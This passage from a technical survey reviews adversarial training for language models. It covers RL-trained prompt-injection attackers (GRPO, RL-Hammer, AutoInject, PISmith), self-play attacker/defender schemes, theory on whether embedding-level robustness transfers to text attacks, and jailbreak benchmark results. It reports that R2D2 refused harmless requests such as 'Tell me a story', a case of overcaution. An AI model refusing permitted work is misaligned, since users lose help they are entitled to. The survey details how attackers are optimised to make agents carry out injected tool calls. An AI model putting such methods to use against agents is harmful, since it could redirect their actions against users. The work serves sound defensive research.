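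Prompt injections are harder to search for than jailbreaks in one respect. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a jailbreak only has to make the target generally compliant, whereas an injection has to produce a specific tool call with the right parameters. An injection meant to send an email fails if the agent sends it to the wrong address. Software can easily check whether an injection succeeded, but a yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. He et al. therefore have a judge model rate how close the agent came to completing the injected task.

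### How GRPO trains an attacker

Most recent RL attackers learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers also use to train models on mathematics and code. For one task, the attacker writes a group of K injections. The developer puts each one into the email or web page, runs the target and gives a reward of 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO then converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

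$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},\qquad \bar r=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}r_j,\qquad \sigma_r=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

r̄ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes eight injections and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Other results for a group of eight work out as follows:

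| Successes | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. But if all eight injections fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

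The update itself minimises the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon_c,1+\epsilon_c)A_i\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where ρᵢ is the probability of injection i under the attacker's new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. With ε_c at 0.2, a successful injection stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, which prevents a single lucky group from changing the attacker too much. The last term penalises the attacker π for moving away from the original language model π_ref.

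GRPO updates the attacker with gradients that pass through the attacker's weights. It needs only a reward from the target, so it works even when the target makes tool calls that would block a gradient attack.

### Learning when almost every attempt fails

Groups with no successes are common when the target is well defended. If each injection has a 1% chance of working, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no success. A developer training a model on mathematics can start with easier problems, but the difficulty of an attack depends mostly on the target.

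In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an attacker. With plain GRPO, its success rate was about 60% against an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero against defended ones. Training it on the undefended model first and then switching to a defended one didn't help, because by then the attacker had overfitted to the undefended model. Partway through the training on the undefended model, though, it occasionally found a strategy that also worked on the defended one.

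Their method, RL-Hammer, therefore trains against an easy target and a robust one at the same time. For a weight α between 0 and 1, each injection earns

$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if it succeeds against both}\\ \alpha&\text{if it succeeds only against the robust target}\\ 1-\alpha&\text{if it succeeds only against the easy target}\\ 0&\text{if it fails against both}\end{cases}$$

An attacker trained on both an easy target and a robust one can learn even when no injection in a group works against the robust target, because some may work against the easy one, so the rewards differ. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated agents with two tools each, an attacker trained only on the easy target never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained on both succeeded in 98% of cases.

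Wen and colleagues also removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, since an attacker doesn't need to keep its general abilities. To stop the attacker from producing endless repetitive text, they rewarded it only when the injection was in a required format. When they rewarded the format separately, the attacker learned to follow the format rather than to attack.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr create differences between failures in another way. Their attacker, AutoInject, writes a string that goes after a fixed instruction. A feedback model compares each new string x with the best one so far, x*, and estimates the probability that x is more likely to work. The reward is a weighted sum:

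$$R=\alpha\,r^{\text{sec}}+\beta\,r^{\text{util}}+\gamma\,r^{\text{pref}},\qquad r^{\text{pref}}=P(x\succ x^{*})$$

The reward r^sec is for the attack's success, and r^util is an optional reward for letting the user's own task succeed too. The comparison score r^pref can take any value from 0 to 1, so eight failed strings will usually get eight different rewards. However, the feedback model judges how promising the strings look, not how the target reacted to them. GRPO also rescales the differences within each group, so when every attack fails, even small errors in these judgements can have a large effect on training.

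The feedback model's comparisons still helped against a difficult target. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tested AutoInject on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work through longer tasks with many tools. Each attack could use up to 260 queries. Removing the feedback model lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5-nano from 36.6% to 25.0%, and removing the GRPO training lowered it to 19.4%. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, removing the feedback model lowered the rate only from 97.7% to 95.1%.

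*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain reward of 0 or 1 but changes how the attacker explores and learns. The researchers found that standard GRPO fails in two ways. After a few lucky successes, the attacker repeats whatever those injections had in common, and its entropy (how varied its word choices are) collapses. Even when the attacker keeps exploring, it learns too slowly from its rare successes.

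PISmith adds a bonus for entropy, but only while entropy is below a cap. Without the cap, the bonus would dominate early training and push the attacker towards incoherent text. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each success by a factor γ. Both the bonus's weight β and the factor γ depend on the mean reward. While r̄ is below a threshold τ, they are

$$\beta=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau},\qquad \gamma=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

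Yin and colleagues set τ to 0.5 and the maximum γ to 5, and used groups of 15. If one injection in a group succeeds, its ordinary advantage is 3.74, which balances the 14 failures at −0.27 each. PISmith multiplies the success's advantage by about 4.5, to 16.7, so it far outweighs all the failures combined. Yin and colleagues argue that this is justified because a success reveals a concrete weakness in the target, while a failure gives little guidance on what to try next. The extra weight disappears as the mean reward approaches 0.5.

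The two changes depend on each other, because giving successes extra weight does nothing in a group that has none. Yin and colleagues tested this against an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Meta-SecAlign, averaging results over 13 sets of tasks. With one attempt per case, plain GRPO had an attack success rate of 5%. Adding only the extra weight raised it to 9%, adding only the entropy bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%.

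### A trained attacker or a fresh search

Training an attacker takes many queries before it produces a useful attack, while a search takes about the same number on every case. Yin and colleagues counted queries to the target in the same tests, which had 1,700 cases. Their comparison includes PAIR, TAP and a search that rewrites injections using a library of known strategies. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the number of cases beyond which PISmith needs fewer queries.

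| Attacker | Queries for training | Queries per case | Total for 1,700 cases | PISmith uses fewer queries beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0 | 43.8 | 74,460 | 444 cases |
| TAP | 0 | 48.3 | 82,110 | 392 cases |
| Strategy search | 0 | 114.2 | 194,140 | 144 cases |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 10 | 47,000 | Any number |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | – |

A tester with 100 cases would therefore use fewer queries by searching, while a developer who needs thousands of training examples would use fewer by training an attacker. The difference was even larger per successful attack, with the searches needing a few hundred queries and PISmith about two, including its training. All the attackers in these tests started from the same small language model, so a search with a stronger model might do better. The query counts leave out the computation for updating an RL attacker's weights and for running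 a search's attacker and judge models.

He and colleagues don't use search to build training sets because it would take too many runs of the agent. Their training set has 560 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks, so a genetic search with 248 attempts on every pair would take almost 139,000 runs, each of which can involve several tool calls. They use TAP and genetic search to test the finished models instead.

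Reinforcement learning saves queries only if the attacker can reuse what it has learned. AutoInject trains on one pair of tasks at a time, so 1,700 cases could take up to 442,000 queries. Some of its strings can be reused against other models. When the injected task stayed the same, strings trained on GPT-5-nano succeeded in 45.0% of trials against GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

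Training a separate attacker for each case can still be worthwhile when the target is hard to attack. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr compared AutoInject with their own version of a genetic search, using the same number of queries for each. The two performed about equally well against open models with 4 billion parameters. Against GPT-5-nano on the banking tasks, AutoInject had an attack success rate of 36.6%, compared with 13.9% for the genetic search.

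### Mode collapse

An RL attacker can produce thousands of successful injections that all exploit the same weakness. This is called mode collapse, and it happens because the attacker gets as much reward for repeating one reliable strategy as for finding another. One strategy is enough to show a developer that a model is vulnerable, but a model trained on thousands of versions of that strategy may learn to resist only that strategy.

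RL-Hammer shows how severe the collapse can be. Wen and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on fixed sentences to put before and after the injected task, whatever the task was. They note that one could discard the attacker and use those sentences as a template, so the result of training can be a static attack. Attackers trained from different random starting points settled on different strategies, so a developer could get some variety by training several of them, which would take several times the compute.

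Wen and colleagues tried to make one attacker's injections more varied by rewarding differences between them. They measured difference by wording, by meaning, and by a language model's assessment. The attacker scored well on whichever measure it trained on, and at least 97% of its attacks still succeeded. But when the researchers read the injections, they often found that they used the same strategy. For example, an attacker rewarded for different wording changed capitalization and swapped words, while one rewarded for different meaning put an irrelevant question in front of the same core text.

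Checking with a second measure doesn't solve the problem. The irrelevant questions also caused the language model judge to underrate how similar the injections were. It gave them a similarity of 0.01, compared with 0.96 for injections from an attacker with no diversity reward. These measures compare whole texts, so unrelated words count as much as the part that redirects the agent.

PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness, because an attacker can vary its words without varying its strategy. The bonus also shrinks as the attacker succeeds more often. As He and colleagues point out, this reduces the pressure to explore just when the attacker has found an attack it can repeat.

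He and colleagues tried to measure directly how varied the attackers' strategies were. A language model described how each successful injection redirected the agent, and an algorithm reduced these descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. Another language model then rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the list explained injections from ChatInject, an attack that neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith had used. If an attacker kept finding relevant new strategies, the score should rise during training. For RL-Hammer, it levelled off at about 0.20 against a small Qwen model and 0.35 against a small Llama model. For PISmith, it stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine measurements.

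The scores only roughly indicate how many strategies an attacker has found, because they depend on the judgement of language models and on a single unseen attack. A fall in the scores is also odd, since the set of injections used to build the list only grows. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may crowd out rare ones when the algorithm builds the list. Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward for successful injections that the current list explains poorly.

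### Self-play: training the attacker and defender together

Another way to discourage repetition is to keep updating the target model. Once the target has learned to resist a strategy, the attacker no longer earns a reward for repeating it. Developers have often done this in rounds, training an attacker against a fixed target, then training the target on the resulting attacks, and starting again. MART (2023) used this approach. In self-play, the attacker and target instead learn continuously.

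*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. In this method, called Self-RedTeam, the model first rewrites a harmful or harmless request as an attack, then answers it as the defender. The model can reason privately in each role before it writes. The harmless requests matter because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

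The defender earns a reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It earns a second reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses the same amount for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both rewards. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping the original request's intent, and both roles earn a bonus for using the required format.

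Liu and colleagues justify the design with a simplified version of the game, in which a reward model gives each prompt x and answer y a score r between −1 and 1. The attacker A tries to lower the average score, and the defender D tries to raise it:

$$\min_{A}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb E\,[\,r(x,y)\,],\qquad x\sim A,\quad y\sim D(x)$$

If a plain refusal always scores exactly zero, then at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The defender can guarantee zero by always refusing, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to it, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

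The guarantee depends on how accurately the reward model measures safety, and training may never reach an equilibrium. An attacker may stop finding successful prompts because of mode collapse, in which it generates only a narrow range of prompts, rather than because the model has become robust.

In experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success rates by up to 95% on models that had already had safety training. This was the best result across 14 safety benchmarks. Its attacks were also 17.8% more diverse in meaning, by one measure, than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Wen and colleagues' results suggest caution about such measures, but Liu and colleagues also saw the fixed-defender attacker keep returning to a few themes.

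Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender, and that shared weights can mix up the two objectives. For instance, the attacker may learn to refuse to write attacks. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. For the Llama experiments, they had to start the attacker from a version with its refusals removed, because the ordinary model would not write attacks.

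They also object to giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward. If a judge prefers good answers, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, much as an untargeted latent attack can. AdvGame instead gives each side its own goal:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Redirect the user to safe, related information | Make the defender comply |
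| Harmless | Comply | Make the defender redirect the user |

Gibberish achieves none of these goals. But the objection doesn't fully describe Self-RedTeam. Its reward depends only on whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, so gibberish in reply to a harmless request would probably earn the defender the full reward. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's rewards alone could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, and they offer extra training on normal answers to prevent this.

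AdvGame's judge compares pairs of texts instead of scoring them one at a time, because Paulus and colleagues consider comparisons more reliable. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, then uses those answers to compare the two versions. An attack therefore has to work against the better of the defender's two answers. A version that changes the meaning of the original request loses to one that preserves it.

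Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B this way. They report state-of-the-art results on the HarmBench jailbreak benchmark and greater robustness to strong adaptive attacks than earlier defended models, with little or no loss of usefulness.

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both train models to handle harmful requests, so their results concern jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-Red applies self-play to prompt injections as well.

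## Theory: when robustness to internal perturbations should extend to text

A developer who trains against an attacker that writes text is training on the kind of input that outsiders send. Embedding and latent attacks produce vectors that nobody can type, so a developer who relies on them needs a reason to expect the robustness to carry over to text. The simplest reason would be that the internal perturbations already cover every change text can cause inside the model.

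### The inclusion argument

Every text t puts the model into some internal state, E(t). Let T be the set of attack texts, S the set of internal states that the training attacker can reach, and ℓ(s) the model's loss in state s. If S contains E(t) for every text in T, then

$$\max_{t\in T}\ \ell\big(E(t)\big)\ \le\ \max_{s\in S}\ \ell(s)$$

because the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. A model with a low loss everywhere in S would therefore withstand every attack text in T, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

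*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses an early version of this idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano's adversary proposes "pseudo-inputs", such as "an input that contains X", without having to write the input itself. If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, Christiano wants the adversary to find one easily. He also wants it to remain easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them. These conditions conflict, because enlarging the set of pseudo-inputs makes failures easier to find but acceptable behaviour harder to achieve.

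Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, apply similar reasoning to hidden layers. They point out that real inputs can't produce every hidden state, and they count this as an advantage because the attacker can trigger a failure directly in the hidden layers even when the developer doesn't know which input would cause it. To keep the attacker out of irrelevant states, they clip the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same training batch.

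The inclusion argument holds only if S contains the states that attack texts cause and the model is robust throughout S. Whether S contains those states depends on its geometry, and it usually doesn't when S is limited to the small perturbations in common use. Gradient attacks can't establish that the model is robust throughout S, because they find only a lower bound on the worst loss.

### A worked example in two dimensions

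A hypothetical model has three tokens, each represented by two numbers: A at (1, 0), B at (1, 0.8) and C at (−0.2, 0.5). A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 0.8, and C is 1.3 away. The training attacker may shift each token by up to 0.1.

If the prompt is "A A", the attacker can move each vector anywhere within a circle of radius 0.1 around A, which contains neither B nor C. The permitted region therefore contains only the original prompt out of the nine possible two-token prompts, so inclusion can't explain why training on this region would protect against any other text. The attacker would need a radius of 0.8 to cover the four prompts made of A and B, and 1.3 to cover all nine.

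Measurements from real models show a similar pattern. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour, where distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance is 0.106. The perturbations studied there have a radius of 0.001, so they would have to be 30 times larger to reach even the closest neighbour.

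That radius comes from work on mathematical guarantees, and adversarial training uses larger ones. But even at 10% of the average embedding's length, the largest radius in Xhonneux and colleagues' main tests, one embedding of average length would fall in another's ball only if the two pointed within about six degrees of each other. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some tokens lie unusually close together, but swapping such tokens tends to have little effect on the output.

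Conversely, most of the permitted region doesn't correspond to text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that perturbations substantially changed the model's representations, but mapping each perturbed vector back to the most similar token recovered the original tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that replacing adversarial embeddings with the nearest real tokens stopped the attack from working.

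Xhonneux and colleagues' attacker also cannot insert tokens, because it only shifts the n vectors of an existing prompt. Inserting a sentence of m tokens into an email produces n + m vectors, which the attacker cannot reach at any radius. In the example, it can never turn "A A" into "A A B". A developer can allow for insertions by adding extra slots and optimising their vectors, an approach that SecPO tests on injections.

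Perturbing hidden layers can only partly imitate inserted text. An inserted sentence changes the hidden vectors of the tokens after it, and a latent attack could produce a similar change. But later layers can also attend to the inserted tokens, and a latent attack on the original positions adds no tokens.

### How small shifts might still help

Robustness to internal perturbations can still transfer to a text attack that falls outside the region covered in training. To withstand a shift of 0.1 around A, the model's loss must rise slowly near A. If the loss keeps rising at about the same rate as far as B, the training also helps when an attacker replaces A with B. This transfer depends on how the model extrapolates beyond the region where it trained.

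The attacker can also shift every token at once. As *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) points out, swapping a token changes only one position, so the two distances aren't directly comparable. If a prompt has 100 tokens and each moves by 0.1, the total Euclidean shift is 0.1 × √100 = 1.0, which is more than the 0.8 needed to swap A for B once, although the permitted region still doesn't contain the swap. The combined shift may disturb later layers as much as a change of wording would.

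Training against one kind of perturbation can also make a model less robust to others. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers against small changes to pixels and tested them on 18 other kinds of attack. Some training runs improved robustness to those attacks, but most of the resulting models were more vulnerable than before.

### What larger perturbations change

If the radius is large enough, inclusion holds for every text of the same length. The difficult part is then meeting Christiano's second condition. For jailbreaks, a model could in principle meet it, since producing harmful content is wrong whatever the prompt. But the usual loss also trains the model to refuse, and an unbounded shift can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which the model should not refuse.

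The condition is harder to meet for injections. An unbounded shift can turn one email into any other of the same length, including a different legitimate one. The training target, the correct answer to the original email, would then be wrong. An agent robust to all such shifts would have to give the same answer whatever its data contained.

In practice, developers choose a compromise between robustness and usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with radii between 0.00125 and 0.3. The models ranged from a very robust one that was no longer useful to one that was slightly more useful than the original and less robust.

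Hu and colleagues limited only the number of attack steps. They used 20 for Llama 3 8B and 20 or 40 for Qwen2.5-14B, depending on the method. If each step moved a coordinate by at most 0.1, as in the original signed-gradient attack, 20 steps could move it by at most 2. So the attacker explored one path through an unlimited space, and the resulting model has no guarantee of robustness elsewhere in that space.

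They used XSTest to check whether the models answer safe questions that look dangerous. Llama's score fell from 0.660 to 0.464 after unbounded CAT, and Qwen's fell from 0.748 to 0.544. The lack of a bound may not be the cause, however, because a Llama model that had undergone latent adversarial training with bounded perturbations scored 0.444.

### A linear model in which transfer is provable

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result about transfer in a much simpler model. The prompt contains N examples of a regression problem, each a list of numbers xᵢ with an answer yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The hidden weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples to predict the answer for a new query.

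The model multiplies each xᵢ by an embedding matrix W and passes the results through a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. During training, the attacker shifts the embedding of every example by up to ε to increase the squared error of the prediction. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the inputs of the last m examples by up to ρ. This setup represents training against attacks on embeddings and then facing attacks in text.

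Fu and Wang can't solve the min-max problem directly, so they minimise an upper bound on its loss, for which they find an exact solution. They then prove that the error under an input attack is at most

$$\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(1+m\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The 𝒪 notation leaves out constant factors. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound, even though the test attack changes inputs instead of embeddings. The proof requires the embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs.

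A one-dimensional case shows why this works. If the inputs have variance 1, there are many examples and W is a single number σ, Fu and Wang's solution multiplies the normal prediction by

$$s=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

With σ = 1, a radius of 0.1 gives s = 0.99, a radius of 1 gives 0.5 and a radius of 3 gives 0.1. A shift in the examples changes the prediction in proportion to s, so training reduces the attacker's influence by making the model rely less on all of its examples. With a very large radius, the model ignores the examples and predicts zero, much as an agent could become robust to malicious emails by ignoring all its emails.

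The proof also avoids the gap in the three-token example because its inputs are continuous. An attacker can change them by an arbitrarily small amount, whereas a text attacker has to jump from one token to another. The linear embedding turns an input shift of ρ into an embedding shift of at most σ_max·ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value, so inclusion holds when ε is at least σ_max·ρ. The bound also applies at smaller radii, so it is an example of transfer without inclusion, but only in a model simple enough for extrapolation to be reliable.

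### The embedding matrix and its regulariser

The singular values can matter more to the bound than the radius ε does. Suppose W has singular values of 3 and 1. Leaving out the constants and the factor for the attack, the fraction in the bound is 82 when ε is 0.05 and 41 when ε is 1. If both singular values are 2, the fraction is only 2 when ε is 0.05. Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 in their experiments on language models. Because 0.05⁴ is about 0.000006, a radius that small has almost no direct effect on the bound unless the smallest singular value is tiny too.

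They therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty for uneven singular values to the CAT loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the average singular value, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fu and Wang tested six models, measuring utility by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model. The attack success rates below are averages over five repeated attempts:

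| Model | Training | Utility | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | CAT | 36.7% | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | ER-CAT | 65.1% | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 67.5% | 23.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | ER-CAT | 65.8% | 15.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAT | 45.7% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ER-CAT | 29.7% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

ER-CAT made Vicuna much more useful but somewhat less robust, and made Llama 2 more robust with little loss of utility. On Llama 3.1, it greatly reduced utility and only slightly improved robustness to these two attacks.

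These results are weak evidence for the theory, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. That change alone could have made a model more useful and less robust. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would have separated the effect of the weight from that of the penalty. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 made surprisingly little difference, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser.

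### Why short attacks can protect against longer ones

An earlier analysis uses nearly the same linear model to study the length of an attack. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, let the attacker add extra examples to the end of the prompt and shift their inputs. If training uses m_train added examples and the test attack uses m_test, the part of their bound that depends on these lengths is

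$$\mathcal O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{m_{\text{test}}^2}{m_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The training attack's length therefore only has to grow with the square root of the test attack's length. For example, training on 10 added examples gives the same value against 100 as training on 20 gives against 400. This is because doubling m_train cuts the model's reliance on its examples to about a quarter when the attack dominates the training loss, while doubling m_test only doubles the attacker's influence.

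The result assumes that the attack isn't much longer than the original prompt. It allows shifts about as large as a typical example, so it models token replacement better than a result limited to shifts of a few percent would.

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction by training five language models on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens. Training on 20-token strings was enough to reduce the success of suffix attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every test. The success rate of GCG test attacks correlated strongly with √m_test/m_train on all five models. For other suffix attacks, the correlation often disappeared, in some cases because training had reduced their success to almost zero.

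Longer training strings helped much less against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 84% of the time without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token strings, and 55% after training on 50-token strings. The square-root rule applies to longer attacks of the same kind, so it gives little reason to expect protection against a persuasive paragraph in an email.

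### Optimisation error and data coverage

Both linear analyses average over every possible regression task during training. The developer of a real model has only a finite collection of prompts, so Hu and colleagues separate the failure to find the worst perturbation of each training prompt from the failure to include enough kinds of prompts. With R_found for the average loss under the attacks that training finds, R_emp for the true worst-case loss around the training prompts, and R_pop for the same quantity over the whole distribution, the gap is

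$$R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{found}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{data-coverage error}}$$

Suppose these losses are 0.5 for R_found, 0.7 for R_emp and 2.0 for R_pop. A perfect gradient attack would raise R_found to 0.7, but the gap of 1.3 between R_emp and R_pop would remain. To reduce that gap, the developer needs different prompts.

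Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between data-specific and model-specific prompts. A data-specific prompt, such as a harmful request in the past tense, is likely to accompany a harmful response in natural language. Models learn from much of the same text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt, such as a typical GCG string, is much more strongly associated with harmful responses in one model than in natural language, and it generally doesn't transfer to other models.

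If this account is right, training against gradient attacks mainly repairs weaknesses that an outsider without the weights would struggle to find, and leaves those an outsider can reach by rewording a request. The distinction isn't complete, because similar training methods may give different models the same weakness, even if the prompt that exploits it is rare in natural language.

To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. They generate prompts that might lead to a known harmful response, then run embedding attacks around those prompts. In their jailbreak tests, this combination, called distributional adversarial training, left far fewer requests open to attack than either part alone.

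Their theorem concerns how well the generated prompts represent the real ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta$$

where R_diff is the worst-case loss averaged over generated prompts. The surrogate's error η is the average total variation distance between the generated and real prompts for each harmful response. This distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case, all of that share moves from prompts with a loss of −M to prompts with a loss of M, a difference of 2M.

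With M = 5 and η = 0.02, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. A loss of 1.0 on generated prompts would then mean a loss between 0.8 and 1.2 on real ones. If η were 0.3, the range would be −2 to 4, which is too wide to be informative. Hu and colleagues assume that η is small without measuring it. They also train on the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts for each harmful behaviour, so their training set doesn't follow the distribution in the theorem.

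A more basic problem for security is that R_pop is an average over natural requests. A prompt that appears once in a million requests barely affects R_pop, but an attacker who discovers the prompt can send it every time.

### Which assumptions fail for agents

Hu and colleagues treat harmfulness as a property of the response alone. This fails for agents, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who requested it. A generator that searched for contexts leading to a forwarded email would therefore return many legitimate requests. To exclude these, it would need the user's task and the source of each instruction as inputs. Ordinary emails also rarely contain instructions for AI agents, so a model of natural text may assign injections very low probability.

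The linear analyses have different problems. Their attacker shifts the inputs of examples but leaves the answers and the query unchanged, and in Fu and Wang's version the number of examples is also fixed. An injection can add a passage of any length with instructions for the agent. The regression attacker also tries only to increase the error, whereas an injection usually has to produce one particular tool call, so a limit on average squared error doesn't limit how often an agent sends money to the wrong account.

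It is reasonable to assume a clean query at the start of an agent's task, because the user's request is trusted, but less so after the first tool call. The agent may base its next search or plan on a page the attacker wrote, so the attacker can influence the query as well as the data. The pages an agent reads also depend on its earlier actions, so training that changes those actions also changes the distribution of inputs the developer needs to cover. Both theories assume that this distribution is fixed.

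Even a valid limit on the risk at a single step would allow a larger risk over a whole task. If an agent reads 20 pages that each contain an injection, and has an independent 1% chance of following each one, it has an 18% chance of following at least one.

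## Jailbreak experiments: training on internal perturbations, testing on text

Most experiments on whether white-box training protects against readable attacks concern jailbreaks. Researchers train a model against gradient-based attacks, then test it with a different attack, often PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. These experiments can show that white-box training lowers the success rate of readable attacks. Few also compare it with training on readable attacks, which is necessary to show that a developer should prefer white-box training.

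### R2D2: strong against GCG, weaker against PAIR

R2D2 trains on GCG strings, so its attacker uses gradients but produces text. Mazeika and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, an ordinary chat model built from the same base. GCG succeeded in 5.9% of test cases against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. The R2D2 model also did better than Zephyr against every other attack in the benchmark, but the gains were smaller for PAIR, TAP and an attack based on sampled examples, which all work very differently from GCG. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational ability out of ten, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, while Mistral's own chat version scored 6.5.

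Xhonneux and colleagues later retested R2D2 on 40 harmful requests and found the same pattern. GCG succeeded on 75% of requests against Zephyr and none against R2D2. PAIR's success rate fell only from 87.5% to 60%, according to their results table (their text gives 40%).

They also found that R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. The harmful requests in its training data are mostly commands, and the model refused 23 of 40 harmless ones, including "Tell me a story", though it would tell a story if asked politely. Politely worded harmful requests succeeded 12.5% of the time against R2D2, much less than the 52.5% against Zephyr, so R2D2 had learned more than to refuse commands.

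### CAT and CAPO: large gains on some models only

Xhonneux and colleagues then tested their own methods, CAT and CAPO, which train on embedding attacks. In the table below, AutoDAN is a genetic search that starts from readable jailbreaks, and the in-context attack fills the prompt with 64 examples of a model complying. The test used only 40 requests, so each success raises the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

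| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context | Harmless commands answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None added | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 90% | 7.53 |
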